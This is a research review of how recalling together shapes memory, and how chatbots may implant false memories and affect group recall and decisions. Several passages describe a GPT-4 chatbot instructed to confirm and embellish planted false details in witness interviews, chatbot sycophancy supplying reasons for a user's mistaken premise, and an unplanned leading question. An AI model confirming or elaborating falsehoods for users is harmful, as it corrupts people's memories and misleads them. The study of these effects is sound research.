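Wei and colleagues tested what people remember after recalling material together. They gave 252 students 68 words in four categories, such as kitchen utensils, and two short passages about the sun and sea otters. The students first recalled the material either alone or in pairs that could talk freely. Five minutes, two days or a week later, they all recalled it again alone. The researchers left the five most typical members of each category off the lists to count how often students falsely recalled them.

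| Wei and colleagues | Recalled together | Recalled alone |
|---|---|---|
| First test, score per pair: words | 52% | 60% |
| First test, score per pair: ideas from the passages | 44% | 53% |
| First test, score per pair: typical words not on the list | 15% | 35% |
| Later test, score per person: words | 37% | 34% |
| Later test, score per person: ideas from the passages | 36% | 30% |
| Later test, score per person: typical words not on the list | 20% | 19% |

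On the first test, the pairs who talked recalled less than the pooled individuals, as usual, but they also made far fewer errors. Part of the difference in errors arises because pooling two people's solo lists pools their mistakes too. The rest presumably comes from partners challenging each other's doubtful words, or from people keeping such words to themselves.

On the later test, students who had talked remembered more than students who had not. The main explanation is re-exposure, in which a partner mentions something the other person had forgotten, giving them a second chance to study it. Wei and colleagues conclude that the benefit lasts a week. This seems fair for the word lists, where the lead was five percentage points after five minutes and three after a week. For the passages, the lead was eight points after two days and only two after a week, and the statistical evidence that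 it held steady was weak. Other studies have found no later benefit.

The reduction in errors did not last. Once they were alone again, people who had talked produced as many false words as people who had not. So a conversation can keep a mistake out of the group's account without removing it from anyone's memory. If the four colleagues agree in May that nobody promised the client a discount, the one who thought somebody had may well remember the promise again in June.

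Better memory also need not lead to better decisions. In *Does collaborative remembering serve a directive function?*, Abel (2025) had people in groups of three play a game in which some faces on a screen cooperated with them and others cheated. They took a memory test on the faces, either alone or as a group, and then each chose whom to cooperate with. Players favored the faces that had cooperated with them before. But in three experiments, recalling the faces together did not improve these choices, even for faces that only another member of the group had met. The game is very different from planning a product launch, but the result is a reason not to assume that what people hear from their colleagues will guide what they do.

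### What a speaker leaves out

Listeners can also forget details that nobody mentions. Psychologists already knew that when people recall part of what they know about a subject, the related parts they skip become harder for them to remember. Cuc, Hirst and Koppel (2007), in *Silence Is Not Golden*, showed that this happens to listeners too, an effect they called socially shared retrieval-induced forgetting.

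*Investigating the Cognitive Neural Mechanisms of Socially Shared Retrieval-Induced Forgetting* explains the usual procedure. Two people each study words from several categories, such as "apple" and "pear" under fruit, and "hammer" and "saw" under tools. One then practices recalling some of the words aloud, perhaps "apple", while the other listens. Afterwards both try to recall all the words. Neither "pear" nor "hammer" came up during practice, so lack of practice alone should affect them equally. If the listener recalls "pear" less often than "hammer", the cause must be that the speaker mentioned a related word, "apple".

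Cuc and colleagues found this pattern with word pairs, stories, and free conversation. It has also appeared with important personal memories. *Memory's Malleability* describes a study in which strangers who had been in New York on September 11, 2001, talked with each other about that day. Details related to the conversation but not mentioned in it became harder to retrieve for both speaker and listener, even though the two had experienced the day differently.

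This forgetting probably happens because listeners silently search their own memories along with the speaker. It did not occur when experimenters told listeners to judge how smoothly the speaker was recalling rather than whether the speaker was right. The forgetting also seems to affect what people know best. Chu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Item Strength on Retrieval-Induced Forgetting in Social Interaction*, found it for common members of a category but not for uncommon ones, perhaps because the common ones come to mind during the search and listeners have to suppress them.

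In the March dispute, the third colleague's memory that they agreed to ask the client about June is most at risk of being forgotten, because it is closely related to the reply that they moved the launch to June, but the reply leaves it out. Anything they decided about the office lease at the same meeting should be safer.

### Talkative members and supposed experts

*Memory's Malleability* describes work by William Hirst and colleagues in which groups of four read a story, recalled it separately and then discussed it. The members' memories became more alike, and the more a member dominated the conversation, the more the group's version resembled that member's. The researchers call the person who dominates the conversation the "dominant narrator".

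Groups do not seem to choose their narrator for accuracy. Brown, Coman and Hirst tested this in *The role of narratorship and expertise in social remembering* (2009) by falsely telling each group that one member was an expert. The other members were more likely to repeat a speaker's errors in their later recall if the speaker was the supposed expert or the narrator. Being the narrator had the larger effect, so a confident talker can influence what others remember more than someone they believe to be better informed.

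In *The effect of listening to others remember on subsequent memory* (2014), Koppel and colleagues compared speakers whom listeners considered experts with speakers they did not. Listeners adopted more false details from the experts (social contagion) but forgot fewer of the details the experts left out. Similarly, they adopted more false details from a neutral speaker than from an untrustworthy one, and forgot fewer of the details the neutral speaker left out.

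This makes sense if the forgetting comes from searching one's own memory. People who trust a speaker have little reason to check what they hear, so they accept the speaker's additions but forget less, while distrustful listeners do check, which protects them from false additions but makes them more likely to forget. Feeling close to a speaker, unlike trusting one, may increase forgetting. *Memory's Malleability* reports more forgetting when speaker and listener were of the same gender, and suggests affiliation as the reason. Perhaps people search their own memories along with a speaker they feel close to, but not when they defer to the speaker's knowledge. This is unsettled, but it matters for chatbots because people may defer to them without feeling close to them.

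### Predictions for a chatbot

No published experiment appears to have put a chatbot into the standard collaborative recall task and compared the group's score with a nominal baseline. The closest study of a chatbot with several people is *Remini* (2025), in which a chatbot guided loved ones through shared memories. They described the experience as collaborative, and their conversations were more emotional and reflective than those in a comparison group. But the aim was to make people feel good and connected, so the results are weak evidence of how much they remembered correctly.

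In an experiment without chatbots, Peña, Pepe and Rajaram (2026), in *How social is social memory?*, recorded what people in groups recalled, and then presented the same items in the same order to other people as cues from a nonsocial source. These cues impaired recall too, so a source does not have to be human to have this effect. However, people in real groups more often followed a cue with another item from the same category, and the group members' memories overlapped more. A chatbot falls somewhere between these conditions, because its words come from a machine but arrive as a turn in a conversation.

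A chatbot's reply should produce more collaborative inhibition than a colleague's remark does, particularly if it comes first, though this is only a prediction. A colleague mentions one thing and then pauses, while a chatbot usually gives a long, ordered account all at once. In the simulation by Angne and colleagues, a listener ignores a single item from someone else 80% of the time. If the same odds applied to each item in a twenty-item reply, a reader would have about a 1% chance (0.8²⁰) of ignoring all of them, and on average four would shift the reader's context. All the members would be reading the same twenty items, so their contexts should start to converge before any of them had contributed a memory.

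The simulation also suggests that the latest item affects what the group recalls next much more than earlier items do, since the best-fitting value of β was 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1. Chatbots often end a summary with next steps. People who read one to the end should find it easy to remember other things about next steps, and harder to recall what someone said in the first ten minutes.

A chatbot may disrupt recall less than this. The estimate of 0.2 comes from single words that a computerized voice read out one at a time, while people can skim a written reply or finish their own train of thought before looking at it. After several weeks, an accurate account may even help by bringing the original occasion back to mind. Some recent research on cues suggests this can happen when people have lost touch with that occasion. But the chatbot was not at the meeting, and its account follows an order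 that none of the colleagues used when they stored the meeting in memory. In *Collaborative encoding with a new categorization task*, people who studied with one partner and recalled with a different one showed less organized recall than the other participants, which suggests that the new partner disrupted them.

In a human group, people disrupt each other's recall, but they don't disrupt a chatbot that is reading from the minutes. What they write in the thread can still change its answer, however. This one-sided disruption makes the group's total misleading. Suppose the three people whose pooled solo recall was 16 are joined by a chatbot that can supply ten items, seven of which are among those 16. The proper baseline is now 19. If the people and the chatbot together produce 17, the people will see that they beat the 16 they could have managed without it. But they have still lost two of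 the nine items that only they knew, which nobody can recover from the minutes.

A chatbot that supplies most of the details may also act as the dominant narrator, in which case the group's account should drift toward its version. This prediction is less certain because Hirst and colleagues studied people who dominated a whole conversation, whereas a chatbot may post only one long message. Four people who then argue for ten minutes could easily influence the group's account more than the chatbot does, though probably not if they spend that time discussing its summary point by point.

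The prediction about omitted details depends on trust. Readers who take the chatbot for an expert will probably do little searching of their own memories, and so keep their memories of whatever it leaves out. The third colleague would still remember the plan to ask the client, but might see no reason to bring it up. Readers who distrust the chatbot, like many of the people Meske and colleagues interviewed, will probably check each statement against what they remember, and may then find the related details it omitted harder to retrieve. If so, telling people to check a chatbot's account against their memories would do some harm, though probably less than believing a wrong account would.

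An accurate account should also re-expose everyone to what happened in the meeting, which could help them remember somewhat more of it a week later, when the chatbot is not there to ask. But readers who trust the account enough to stop checking it would also be studying any mistakes it contains.

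## False memories picked up from a chatbot

A mistake that someone studies in this way may come back later as a memory. The third colleague, who remembers only a plan to ask the client about June, might read the chatbot's reply in May, let the matter drop, and in July falsely remember the moment when everyone agreed to move the launch. That would be social contagion of memory from a chatbot instead of a person. But a wrong answer in July would not prove it. The colleague might have misremembered the plan as an agreement on June even without the chatbot, or might say June to avoid reopening the argument. Psychologists designed the contagion experiments to rule out such explanations, and the studies with chatbots do this less thoroughly.

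### Telling a false memory from a polite answer

The missing-toaster experiment comes from Roediger, Meade and Bergman. *How social interactions affect emotional memory accuracy* (Kensinger, Choi and colleagues, 2016) credits them with the standard procedure. The volunteer and the actor study the same six household scenes, so the researchers know what both have seen. Some volunteers who hear no false suggestions still put a toaster on their final solo list, because kitchens usually have one. The researchers therefore count only the excess over this baseline as contagion.

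The excess was larger when people had seen the scenes for 15 seconds rather than 60, and larger for a toaster than for oven mitts, which people expect less. For the same reasons, people who only half followed the meeting should easily pick up a false but plausible launch date.

These cases are failures of source monitoring, the judgment of where a remembered detail came from. *The AI Memory Gap* (Zindulka, Goller and colleagues, 2025) explains that people make this judgment from the qualities of the memory itself, such as how much visual detail it has, when and where it seems to have happened, how it felt, and whether they remember working it out. When these clues are not enough, people go by how familiar the detail is or how easily it comes to mind. A volunteer who pictured a toaster on hearing the word may later have an image detailed enough to mistake for a memory of seeing one. A chatbot's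 prose is very easy to read, which could make its details feel more like the reader's own.

Someone who lists the toaster may be going along with the actor, believe the actor without remembering a toaster, or remember seeing one. *In search of a Goldilocks zone for credible AI* (Allan, Oren and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes normative influence, which comes from wanting to agree with others, from informational influence, which comes from wanting to be right. Testing each person alone removes most of the normative influence but not the informational influence, since a person who thinks the actor has a good memory has a sensible reason to list the toaster.

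Some researchers therefore add a source test, in which volunteers say whether each object was in the picture or came from the other person. In later experiments with the same procedure, volunteers said that some of the actor's objects had been in the pictures, even after a warning that the actor's answers might have misled them. False memories became more common the more often the actor had repeated an item. A real actor also misled people more than a simulated partner did, which is a reason to expect somewhat less contagion from a machine.

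People probably feel less need to be polite to a machine than to a person. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), which reviews this research, describes normative pressure from robots as generally weak, though stronger when the robot looks or behaves more like a person. Informational pressure from a machine need not be weaker. Allan and colleagues showed people household scenes and then had them choose between two answers about the contents, with a partner's choice to help them. Some people believed the partner was a person and others believed it was an AI that classifies images, but both groups followed the partner about equally. In the first experiment, people also rated their own memory as less reliable when comparing it with the AI's than with a person's, although both partners were right only half the time.

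In the second experiment, the partner attached a likelihood to each choice. People followed choices marked "very likely" and "likely" more than those marked "as likely as not", although choices at every level were still right only half the time and so were no help. Because people answered with the partner's choice fresh in mind, the results mix deference with changes in memory.

### A robot that doubted its own words

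Huang, Cheng and Rajaram (2023), in *Unavoidable Social Contagion of False Memory From Robots to Humans*, replaced the actor with a social robot and controlled what it said. In two experiments with a total of 120 people, the robot occasionally supplied a false word before a recognition test, in which people judge which words they have studied. The robot influenced people as much as a human did. Of its false words, 77% became false memories, although the words were neutral and unmemorable.

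That 77% appears to be the share of false words that people accepted, with no baseline subtracted. People "recognize" some words that nobody suggested to them, so the robot's effect was presumably smaller. Comparing the robot with a human is more informative because the rest of the task stays the same.

The robot also warned people about its own errors, but a single warning did not reduce the contagion. More frequent warnings, attached to particular words, made people more cautious overall, but they still formed false memories of the words that carried a warning. Huang and colleagues recommend that designers keep conversational agents from giving uncertain information or, failing that, have them warn often, though the results support the first recommendation much better than the second.

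A notice under a chat window that the system can make mistakes is like the single warning. A chatbot's answer such as "I'm not certain, but I think it was June" is like the warning about a particular word. If the result also holds for chatbots, the third colleague could read that answer, notice the doubt, and later remember June but forget the doubt.

Research on warnings from people is more encouraging. *The history of an idea* (Loftus, Sutton and colleagues, 2025) reviews fifty years of work on misinformation and describes a 2014 meta-analysis in which warnings given after the misinformation reduced its effect by nearly half. Results in individual studies ranged from no benefit to complete protection. Warnings about particular items worked much better than general ones, and warnings given beforehand helped at first but lost effectiveness after long delays. Perhaps the robot's warnings failed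 because it expressed doubt about a word but supplied it anyway, whereas a person who says a claim is wrong gives the listener something more definite to remember.

Huang and colleagues' robot was physically present and controlled by the researchers, whereas a chatbot appears on a screen without a face and composes its own replies. The robot experiments make contagion from a chatbot likely, but they cannot show how large the effect would be.

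### An interviewer that confirms wrong answers

Most studies of chatbots have borrowed from research on eyewitnesses rather than from the procedure with the actor. Loftus and colleagues describe an early example of eyewitness research, from 1974, in which the wording of a question gave people a false impression of car accidents they had watched on film. People asked how fast the cars were going when they "smashed into" each other gave higher speeds than people asked the same question with the word "hit". A week later, they were also more likely to remember broken glass, although there was none.

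Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, tested whether a chatbot makes such questions more misleading. They showed 200 people a silent security video of an armed robbery, had them play Pac-Man for two and a half minutes, and assigned fifty to each of four conditions. The control group had no interview. A second group filled in a survey with 25 yes-or-no questions, five of which contained a false detail. One mentioned the place "where the robbers dropped off the car", although the robbers had come on foot. A third group answered the same questions from a scripted chatbot, and a fourth from a chatbot running on GPT-4, which also commented on their answers. Everyone then took a memory test, and 194 of them took it again a week later.

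| False memories, as a share of the five misleading items | Same day | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Generative chatbot | 36.4% | 36.8% |

The 36.4% is an average of 1.82 false memories out of five, though Chan and colleagues sometimes describe it as a share of users. The scripted chatbot's results did not differ reliably from the survey's, so there is little evidence that a chat window alone misleads people. Adding GPT-4's comments raised the rate further, but the difference from the scripted chatbot was barely statistically significant (p = 0.04).

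The researchers had instructed GPT-4 to confirm answers that matched the false details, with phrases such as "in line with the evidence", and often to elaborate on them. When one participant agreed that there was a camera where the robbers left the car, the chatbot confirmed this, added that the camera had probably filmed the vehicle, and praised the participant's attention to detail. Another participant doubted that any robber had a tattoo. The chatbot replied that this did not match "the records we have" and that few people had noticed the tattoo. On the test, this participant reported seeing a tattoo.

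The 36.4% figure comes from a chatbot instructed to mislead, so ordinary chatbots should do less harm. They could still reinforce false memories, though. Chan and colleagues point to sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with their users. If someone wrongly remembers that a launch was moved to June and asks "Why did we move the launch to June?", the chatbot may supply reasons. Loftus, who worked on the study, told The Atlantic for *Chatbots Are Primed to Warp Reality* that slipping a falsehood into a seemingly unrelated question is one of the most powerful ways to alter a memory, whether a person or a machine does it.

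The usual summary, that the chatbot tripled false memories, describes the same-day results, when the chatbot group's rate was about 3.4 times the control group's. A week later it was 1.8 times. The chatbot group's rate had not fallen, but the control group's had nearly doubled, perhaps because the first memory test also asked about the false details. A person who reads a question about a robber's tattoo may remember the tattoo a week later and forget the question. If so, the ratio of 1.8 understates the difference between the chatbot group and people who never encountered the false details, but it is still the better guide to what lasted in this experiment.

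Chan and colleagues also report that the chatbot made people more confident in their false memories, which is harder to interpret. Participants answered on a scale from 1, "definitely no", to 7, "definitely yes", and any answer above 4 counted as a false memory. The confidence score was the answer minus 4, so every false memory scored at least 1. But on the day, the control group averaged 0.48 and the generative chatbot group averaged 1.02. The control average could only fall below 1 if people with no false memories were counted as zeros. The difference in confidence therefore partly reflects the difference in how many false memories people had.

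It is also unclear how many of these were memories in the strict sense, because the test did not ask participants where their answers came from. Participants thought they had talked to a police chatbot, which referred to evidence and records, so a person could reasonably have answered "probably yes" from belief alone. The week's delay makes politeness an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't separate belief from memory. A false belief would still mislead a team that wants to know what happened in March. It might be easier to correct than a false memory, though, since someone who knows that a belief came from the chatbot can drop it on learning that the chatbot was wrong.

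The experiment had no human interviewer who gave the same feedback, so nobody can tell from these results whether a person would have caused more or fewer false memories than the chatbot. Chan and colleagues cite earlier research in which confirming people's answers in witness interviews produced false memories without any AI, so the feedback may well have caused most of the false memories here.

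### Conversations, summaries and witness statements

In *Slip Through the Chat*, Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok, Chan, Loftus and colleagues (2025) tested whether talking with a chatbot causes more false memories than reading what it writes. After 180 people read an article, some read an AI's summary of it, some discussed it with a chatbot, and some did neither. Half of the summaries and half of the discussions were honest, and the rest mixed in false points.

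*Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment with 36 people in each of five conditions. The articles were about elections in Thailand, drug development, and shoplifting in Britain, and the chatbot ran on GPT-4o. Participants later judged whether each of 15 points had appeared in the original article; ten had, and the other five were false.

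People who talked with the misleading chatbot accepted more false points and recognized fewer true ones than any other group. They were also less confident in their true memories than people in the honest conditions. The effect of the misleading summary is less certain. Pataranutaporn and colleagues write that it increased false memories, while Hedrih reports that the increase was too small to rule out chance.

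This test comes closer to a source test than Chan and colleagues' did, because it asked what was in the article rather than what was true. A participant who believed a false point but knew it came from the chatbot should have answered no. Everyone took the test in the same session, so the study cannot show whether the errors lasted. The conversation may have misled people more than a summary simply because they spent longer on the false points or saw them more often. If so, colleagues who argue at length with a wrong reply may be more likely to form false memories from it than if they had read it once.

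In both experiments the researchers supplied the falsehoods. In *Tell Me What I Missed*, Zhou, Gong and colleagues (2026) instead let people use GPT-4 much as they liked. Their 28 participants watched a 36-second security video of a shop robbery, waited 15 minutes, and wrote a witness statement with the chatbot's help. Thirteen used the default GPT-4, and the other 15 used GPT-4 with instructions to follow guidance for police interviews, asking open questions such as "What color was the vehicle?" rather than "Was the vehicle red?" An hour later everyone answered 50 questions about the video.

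The two groups scored almost the same, 24.23 with the default chatbot and 24.20 with the guided one. Zhou and colleagues call the two chatbots equally effective. But with so few people, the study could have missed a real difference of about three points in either direction. And because everyone used GPT-4, the scores do not show whether it helped or harmed anyone's memory.

The groups also differed in other ways, but the researchers tested many relationships in a small sample, so some of these results may be due to chance. In the guided group, people who thought they had understood the event more clearly also tended to remember it better (a correlation of 0.55). The default group showed no such relationship, but people in it who felt they had understood the event rated the chatbot's output as more accurate (0.66). The default group also judged the intruder more harshly. If these results hold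 up in larger samples, open questions may help people know how good their memory is, even when the questions don't improve it.

The study mainly adds evidence of how details enter an account when nobody plants them. Some participants submitted statements that GPT-4 had written entirely. One person in the guided group described changing "it is possible a person fell" to "a person wearing black pants fell" after the chatbot asked for more detail. The black pants may have been a real memory that the question brought back, or a guess made to answer it. Either way, the new wording no longer expressed doubt about whether anyone fell. Zhou and colleagues also show an exchange in which a participant mentioned a man who was "down" and the chatbot went on to ask what happened "after he was killed". An earlier message may have mentioned a death, but if none did, this was a leading question like the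 one about the robbers' car, except that nobody had planned it.

A chatbot's questions can also protect memory. *Collecting initial accounts using ChatCharlie chatbot improves eyewitness memory* (Dando and Adam, 2025) describes a chatbot that asked a planned series of neutral questions and did not comment on whether the answers were true. Ninety people witnessed a staged event. Ten minutes later, a third of them answered ChatCharlie's questions, a third answered a person's, and a third answered none. When a person interviewed them all in full a week later, the ChatCharlie group gave an average of 57 correct details, the group first questioned by a person gave 52, and the group not questioned earlier gave 38. The number of errors did not differ reliably overall. Recalling the event soon afterwards probably strengthened the memory, whoever asked the questions. The colleagues might have avoided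 their dispute if a chatbot had asked each of them after the March meeting, "What did you decide about the launch?"

People also find it harder over time to tell a chatbot's contributions from their own. Zindulka and colleagues had 184 people think up solutions to problems and write a sentence about each, sometimes with a chatbot and sometimes without. A week later, the participants tried to remember the source of each idea and sentence. They did worst when the work was mixed. When the chatbot had helped with the idea but the person had written the sentence alone, the odds of correctly naming the idea's source were 95% lower than when the person had done both alone.

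A drop in odds can sound larger than the corresponding drop in accuracy. If people were right about their own ideas 90% of the time (odds of nine to one), a 95% drop in the odds would leave them right about 31% of the time. That would still be a large loss, and participants overestimated their accuracy for ideas by 12%. The experiment concerned ideas people had produced, not events they had witnessed. Even so, a colleague who drafts an account of the March meeting with a chatbot is also mixing their own contributions with the chatbot's, and could easily come to remember its suggestions as part of what happened.

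No one seems to have published a replication of Chan and colleagues' or Pataranutaporn and colleagues' experiments with a current model. The MIT Media Lab, where the two studies originated, presents them alongside a third on AI-edited images and videos, which does not test conversation. GPT-4 and GPT-4o are now old. A newer model would probably make fewer mistakes of its own, but each mistake would not necessarily have less effect, since the researchers chose the falsehoods in these experiments. The effect might even be stronger if the newer model wrote more convincingly, or if users had come to rely on it because it was usually right.

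### Other people in the conversation

All of these chatbot experiments tested people one at a time. To measure contagion in a group, researchers would need to show several people the same event, let a chatbot supply a false detail while they discussed it, and later test each person alone with a source question. They would also need some groups that heard the same detail from a person and some that did not hear it. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment, so predictions for groups depend on research without chatbots.

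Kensinger and colleagues explain that groups often correct errors because different members tend to have different false memories. If one person "remembers" a word that was not on the list they studied, two others can say that it wasn't. But when a list leads everyone to think of the same missing word, discussion often increases false memories. A chatbot that posts one wrong answer to a whole team resembles the second situation, particularly if everyone would have expected that answer anyway.

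A rough calculation suggests that groups should still be able to correct a false detail. If each of four people had a 36.4% chance of adopting it, as in Chan and colleagues' generative condition, between one and two of them would do so on average. If they did so independently, all four would adopt it less than 2% of the time, so most groups would include someone who hadn't. Members of a group influence one another, though, so the true chance of all four adopting it is probably higher. Someone without the false memory may also not remember the matter at all, like the latecomer to the March meeting, and so have no grounds for objecting.

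Someone who does remember must also speak up, and the group must listen. Even then, a correction may fix only the shared account, as it did for the pairs of students Wei and colleagues studied. The students' mistakes came from their own memories, but there is no obvious reason to expect errors picked up from a chatbot to disappear more easily.

When nobody objects to an error, a group can strengthen the false memory by repeating it. Loftus and colleagues describe an experiment in which people saw a film of a burglary and then encountered the same misinformation either once or three times. Those who encountered it three times were misled more, especially when it came in different forms, such as writing and speech. In a team, one person reads "June" in the thread, a second mentions it on a call, and a third puts it on a slide. Each repetition strengthens the memory and adds another place where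 people remember coming across it, which makes it harder to trace back to the chatbot. Someone using a chatbot alone is less likely to encounter the error in so many forms.

Seeing others agree with a chatbot may matter as well as repetition. Sasaki (2025), in *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*, had people chat with two AI agents, one of which tried to persuade both the person and the other agent. People changed their attitudes more when the second agent gave way than when it held out, and they were especially likely to accept the argument at the moment it gave way. The experiment measured attitudes rather than memories, and the third party was an AI rather than a person. A colleague who writes "yes, that's right" under the chatbot's reply could plausibly have the same effect, and one who writes "I don't think so" could protect the others.

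In Kensinger and colleagues' second experiment, false items with emotional content were less contagious than neutral ones. According to Loftus and colleagues, people also accept misinformation more readily after a long delay, when they can no longer detect the discrepancy with what they saw. The coworkers would therefore probably be easier to mislead about a date from a routine meeting two months ago than about an argument that broke out last week.

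A chatbot can also pick up errors from the group when the conversation thread is its only source. *When Agents "Misremember" Collectively* (2026) describes tests of 13 language models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet, in groups of AI agents. Every model adopted some of the group's false memories. Some models kept them as lasting beliefs, while others corrected themselves. These conversations involved only AI agents, and a chatbot that can check the meeting minutes should be harder to mislead.

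## What a chatbot does to a group discussion

A group can reach a wrong conclusion even when every member remembers correctly, because each may know only some of the relevant facts and the discussion may never combine them. Researchers have tested chatbots in three roles that might help. A chatbot acting as a knowledgeable member contributes its own facts or opinions. A facilitator has no vote but guides the discussion, for instance by asking quiet members what they know. A summarizer restates what the others have said.

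In the dispute about March, a chatbot that quotes the minutes is acting as a knowledgeable member. If it asks the third colleague to explain the plan about the client, it is facilitating, and if it posts "two of you remember June", it is summarizing. One reply can do all three, but the evidence on each differs.

### A city that looks worse to everyone

Psychologists study this kind of failure with the hidden profile, a decision task in which a group can identify the best option only if members pool facts that each holds alone. Stasser and Titus introduced it in 1985. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) uses a version in which five people choose one of three fictional cities to host an event like the Olympics. Ten facts describe each city. A good fact, such as friendly residents, counts as +1, a bad one, such as high humidity, as −1, and an irrelevant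 one as 0. Some facts go to everybody, some to a few members and some to only one.

| Facts available to | Eldoron | Myloria | Cragnio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole group, if pooled | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Blue alone | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Orange alone | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Green, Pink or Red alone | 1 | 3 | 2 |

Eldoron is clearly the better choice when all the facts are combined, but each member's own facts favor Myloria. The facts about Eldoron add up to 6, and no member's share adds up to more than 2, so each member must be missing at least four of its advantages. Myloria scores higher on each member's sheet than it does overall, so each member is also missing at least one of its drawbacks. If the members voted at the start, they would all choose Myloria, even though all the facts they had were true.

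Groups spend much of their discussion on what they all know already, so talking doesn't solve the problem as well as it should. This is partly because a fact that more people know has more chances to be mentioned. If each member has a 30% chance of mentioning any given fact they know, a fact that only one person knows has a 30% chance of coming up, while a fact that all five know has an 83% chance (1 − 0.7⁵). Members also tend to bring up facts that support the option they already prefer, and here they all prefer Myloria.

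*How Can Teams Benefit From AI Team Members?* (Zercher, Jussupow and colleagues, 2025) gives two further reasons, taken from an earlier model of group decisions. Groups often compare preferences and look for a majority instead of pooling information. People also give more credit to a fact that someone else can confirm, which psychologists call social validation. When one member mentions a fact that the others have on their sheets, they nod and repeat it, but if nobody else has the fact, they have only the speaker's word for it. The only colleague who remembers a plan to ask the client has the same difficulty.

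### Getting the facts out

Alsobay and colleagues tested whether a facilitator could help. They assigned 281 groups (1,475 people) to one of four conditions and gave each group ten minutes to discuss the cities in a chat window. Some groups had no facilitator. Others saw a reminder beforehand that people might have different information. The rest had a facilitator, either a sixth participant or a chatbot running on GPT-4o. Neither had any information about the cities, and both had instructions to make sure everyone was heard and to keep track of pros and cons.

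Groups with the chatbot mentioned on average 2.9 more of the 30 facts than groups without a facilitator, and about 2.5 more than groups with a human facilitator. They didn't write significantly more messages, so their messages must have contained more facts on average. The chatbot probably drew out more facts by calling on people, since 68% of its messages addressed a particular member, compared with 25% of the human facilitators' messages. The least active members contributed more facts than their counterparts in groups without a facilitator, while the most active did not. The human facilitators were ordinary participants, so the comparison does not show that a chatbot is better than a trained professional.

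The groups' decisions did not improve.

| Share of groups in which | No facilitator | Reminder | Human | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every member raised at least one fact | 39% | 44% | 47% | 61% |
| The facts raised favored Eldoron | 60% | 48% | 47% | 63% |
| The majority chose Eldoron | 31% | 21% | 30% | 23% |

The differences in the last row are small enough to be chance. A group choosing a city at random would have picked Eldoron a third of the time, so none of the four conditions beat guessing. The experiment could still have missed a real effect on decisions. By a rough calculation, the results are compatible with the chatbot lowering the success rate by about 23 percentage points or raising it by about 7, compared with no facilitator.

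The middle row helps explain the failure. It shows how often a group would have chosen Eldoron by adding up the facts its members had raised. The figure was 60% without a facilitator and only 63% with the chatbot, so the extra facts rarely changed which city was ahead. In at least 40% of the groups with the chatbot, members had raised enough facts to show that Eldoron was better but didn't choose it.

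Alsobay and colleagues found that facts about Myloria seemed to count for more than facts about Eldoron. Each extra point for Eldoron in the facts a group raised went with about 48% higher odds of choosing it over Myloria, while each extra point for Myloria went with roughly half the odds. The researchers suggest that people stayed attached to the city that had looked best on their own sheets. The preference may also have come first, since a group leaning toward Myloria will probably bring up more of its good points.

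The chatbot may also have taken up attention the group needed for thinking. It posted about seven messages of 79 words each, or roughly 550 words to read during a ten-minute chat. The human facilitators' messages totaled about 80 words. Participants rated the chatbot better than a human facilitator at drawing out and combining information, but also more distracting.

The researchers deliberately did not ask the chatbot to recommend a city. Making a recommendation would have made it more like a knowledgeable member of the group, although it would have known only what the group had already told it.

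### A member with some or all of the facts

Zercher and colleagues gave a chatbot facts of its own. In their study, 215 students in 81 teams acted as an airline's selection committee and chose one of four pilots. The best candidate, Gamma, had seven good points and three bad ones, while each of the others had four good and six bad. The researchers divided these 40 points into three profiles, each with 16 points that were in all three and eight that were in no other. Participants had ten minutes to memorize their profile, then discussed the candidates face to face for up to half an hour.

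Among three-person teams without a chatbot, 28.0% chose Gamma, hardly better than the 25% expected from guessing. Among three-person teams that could also consult "Alex", a chatbot running on GPT-3.5 that had all 40 points, 67.9% chose Gamma. In the third condition, two people worked with a version of Alex that had only the third person's profile, and 28.6% of these teams chose Gamma.

The success of the chatbot with all the facts is not very surprising. It recommended Gamma, and about 79% of its teams took the advice, so the experiment cannot show how much the facts would have helped without the recommendation. The participants were also working from memory, while the software could give the chatbot every point again each time someone asked it a question, so the chatbot partly served to remind people of things they had read and forgotten. Teams without a chatbot mentioned only 39% of the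 points unique to one profile, compared with 79% in teams whose chatbot had all the facts.

Workplace chatbots will more often be like the chatbot with one profile. The one Amal asked about the boxes, for example, had the contract but not the phone call. In Zercher and colleagues' experiment, the pairs and their chatbot had all 40 points between them. They talked about more of the unique points than the teams without a chatbot (58% against 39%), and they discussed the chatbot's unique points at length. But in 86% of the pairs, at least one person had preferred the chosen candidate before the discussion. All eight teams that chose Gamma included someone who had favored Gamma from the start.

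In both experiments, information came out in the discussion but mostly failed to change people's minds. Replacing one person with the chatbot that had one profile did not make the decisions worse, but the decisions made by three people could hardly have been worse.

Trust helps to explain why the pairs made so little use of their chatbot's information. On a five-point trust scale covering competence, honesty and goodwill, people gave the chatbot with all the facts an average of 3.47 and the one with a single profile 3.21. Zercher and colleagues attribute the difference to social validation. Every point from the fully informed chatbot was in at least one person's profile, so somebody could recognize it, but nobody could confirm the eight unique points from the other chatbot, which were the ones the pairs most needed from it. In the videos, the pairs often seemed more surprised by unique points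 from the chatbot than by those from a person, and they questioned the chatbot more.

That explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it directly. The chatbot with one profile also recommended the wrong candidate, because its facts favored that candidate, and this may have reduced the pairs' trust in it. Most pairs were right to reject its advice, but they made too little use of its facts. Nobody had told them how much information the chatbot had. If it had stated that it had one of the three profiles, they might have treated its advice as a partial view and its unusual facts as information they were missing.

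Social validation could also lead a group to trust a chatbot more than it should. Suppose the chatbot begins a reply about March by restating what the colleagues have just written in the thread. Each colleague can confirm part of the reply, and may then be more willing to accept an added claim that none of them can check. This is an inference from the experiment with the pilots, in which all of the chatbot's facts were supposed to be true.

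### How an accurate summary can steer

Summarizing looks like the least risky role, because a good summary adds nothing new. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) tested this role in two experiments, in which 879 people in groups of three helped divide $7,200 of real money among nine charities. Each round concerned three of the charities. Members privately wrote down how they would split the money, chatted for five minutes, and then wrote down a split again. Groups whose members agreed more had more influence on the final donations.

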